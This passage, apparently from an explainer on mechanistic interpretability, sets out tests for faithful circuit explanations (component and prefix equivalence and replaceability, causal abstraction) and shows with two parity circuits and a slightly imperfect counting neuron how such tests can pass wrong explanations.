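| Component equivalence | One step of the explanation, starting from the model's own previous activations, gives the same result as that step of the model |
| Prefix replaceability | The model's final answer stays the same when the explanation replaces every step up to a given one |
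| Component replaceability | The final answer stays the same when the explanation replaces one step only |

The prefix tests check for small errors that can build up from step to step. If each of ten steps is right 99% of the time and the errors are independent, all ten are right only about 90% of the time. Palumbo and colleagues note that Nanda and colleagues' well-known analysis of a modular addition model gave evidence similar to the two component tests but none similar to the prefix tests.

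They applied the standard to a two-layer transformer that classifies logical formulas by whether they can be true. Each formula had ten clauses with two terms each and up to five variables, and the model classified 99.76% of test formulas correctly. According to their explanation, the first layer parses the clauses and the second evaluates the formula under different true-or-false values for the variables. They report that the evidence supports all four axioms, which they consider necessary but perhaps not sufficient.

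These tests can separate the two parity circuits only if the researcher divides the model finely enough. If the researcher treats the whole feed-forward layer as one step that computes the parity of three bits, both circuits pass all four tests.

Suppose the researcher instead treats the hidden neurons as a separate step and explains the counting circuit as a set of pattern detectors. This explanation fails the equivalence tests. The patterns 001, 010 and 100 all produce the activations 1, 0, 0, so no translation rule can identify which one is present, and the explanation is right on at most six of the eight patterns. The reverse explanation, which describes the detector circuit by the number of ones, also fails. It is right on at most seven patterns, because 000 and the patterns with two ones leave every detector at zero.

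The replaceability tests would miss the first mistake. The researcher can translate "001", "010" and "100" into the activations 1, 0, 0, translate "111" into 3, 2, 1, and set all three neurons to zero for the even patterns. The circuit then gives the right answer every time.

Causal abstraction, the approach behind the algorithm-first search, has a similar weakness. It tests an explanation by swapping activations between runs and comparing the final outputs. If the explanation has a single variable for "which odd pattern is present, if any", and the researcher assigns it to the whole hidden layer, every swap gives the parity of the input that supplied the activations, so the explanation passes for all 64 pairs of inputs in both circuits. It passes even though the counting neurons do not record which single bit is 1.

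Very flexible translation rules cause a further problem. He and colleagues cite *The non-linear representation dilemma* (2025), by Sutter and colleagues, for the warning that causal abstraction can be too permissive. A slightly imperfect counting neuron shows how this can happen. Suppose r₁ has weights of 1, 0.99 and 1.01 on the left, centre and right bits. Its activation is then different on all eight patterns:

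| 000 | 010 | 100 | 001 | 110 | 011 | 101 | 111 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.99 | 1 | 1.01 | 1.99 | 2 | 2.01 | 3 |

A rule with enough cut-offs could compute any function of the three bits, including parity, from this one neuron's activation, even though the neuron does little more than count. Allowing only one cut-off per neuron would prevent this. Testing the rule on new rows would also prevent it, if the other 98 cells change the activation by more than about 0.01.
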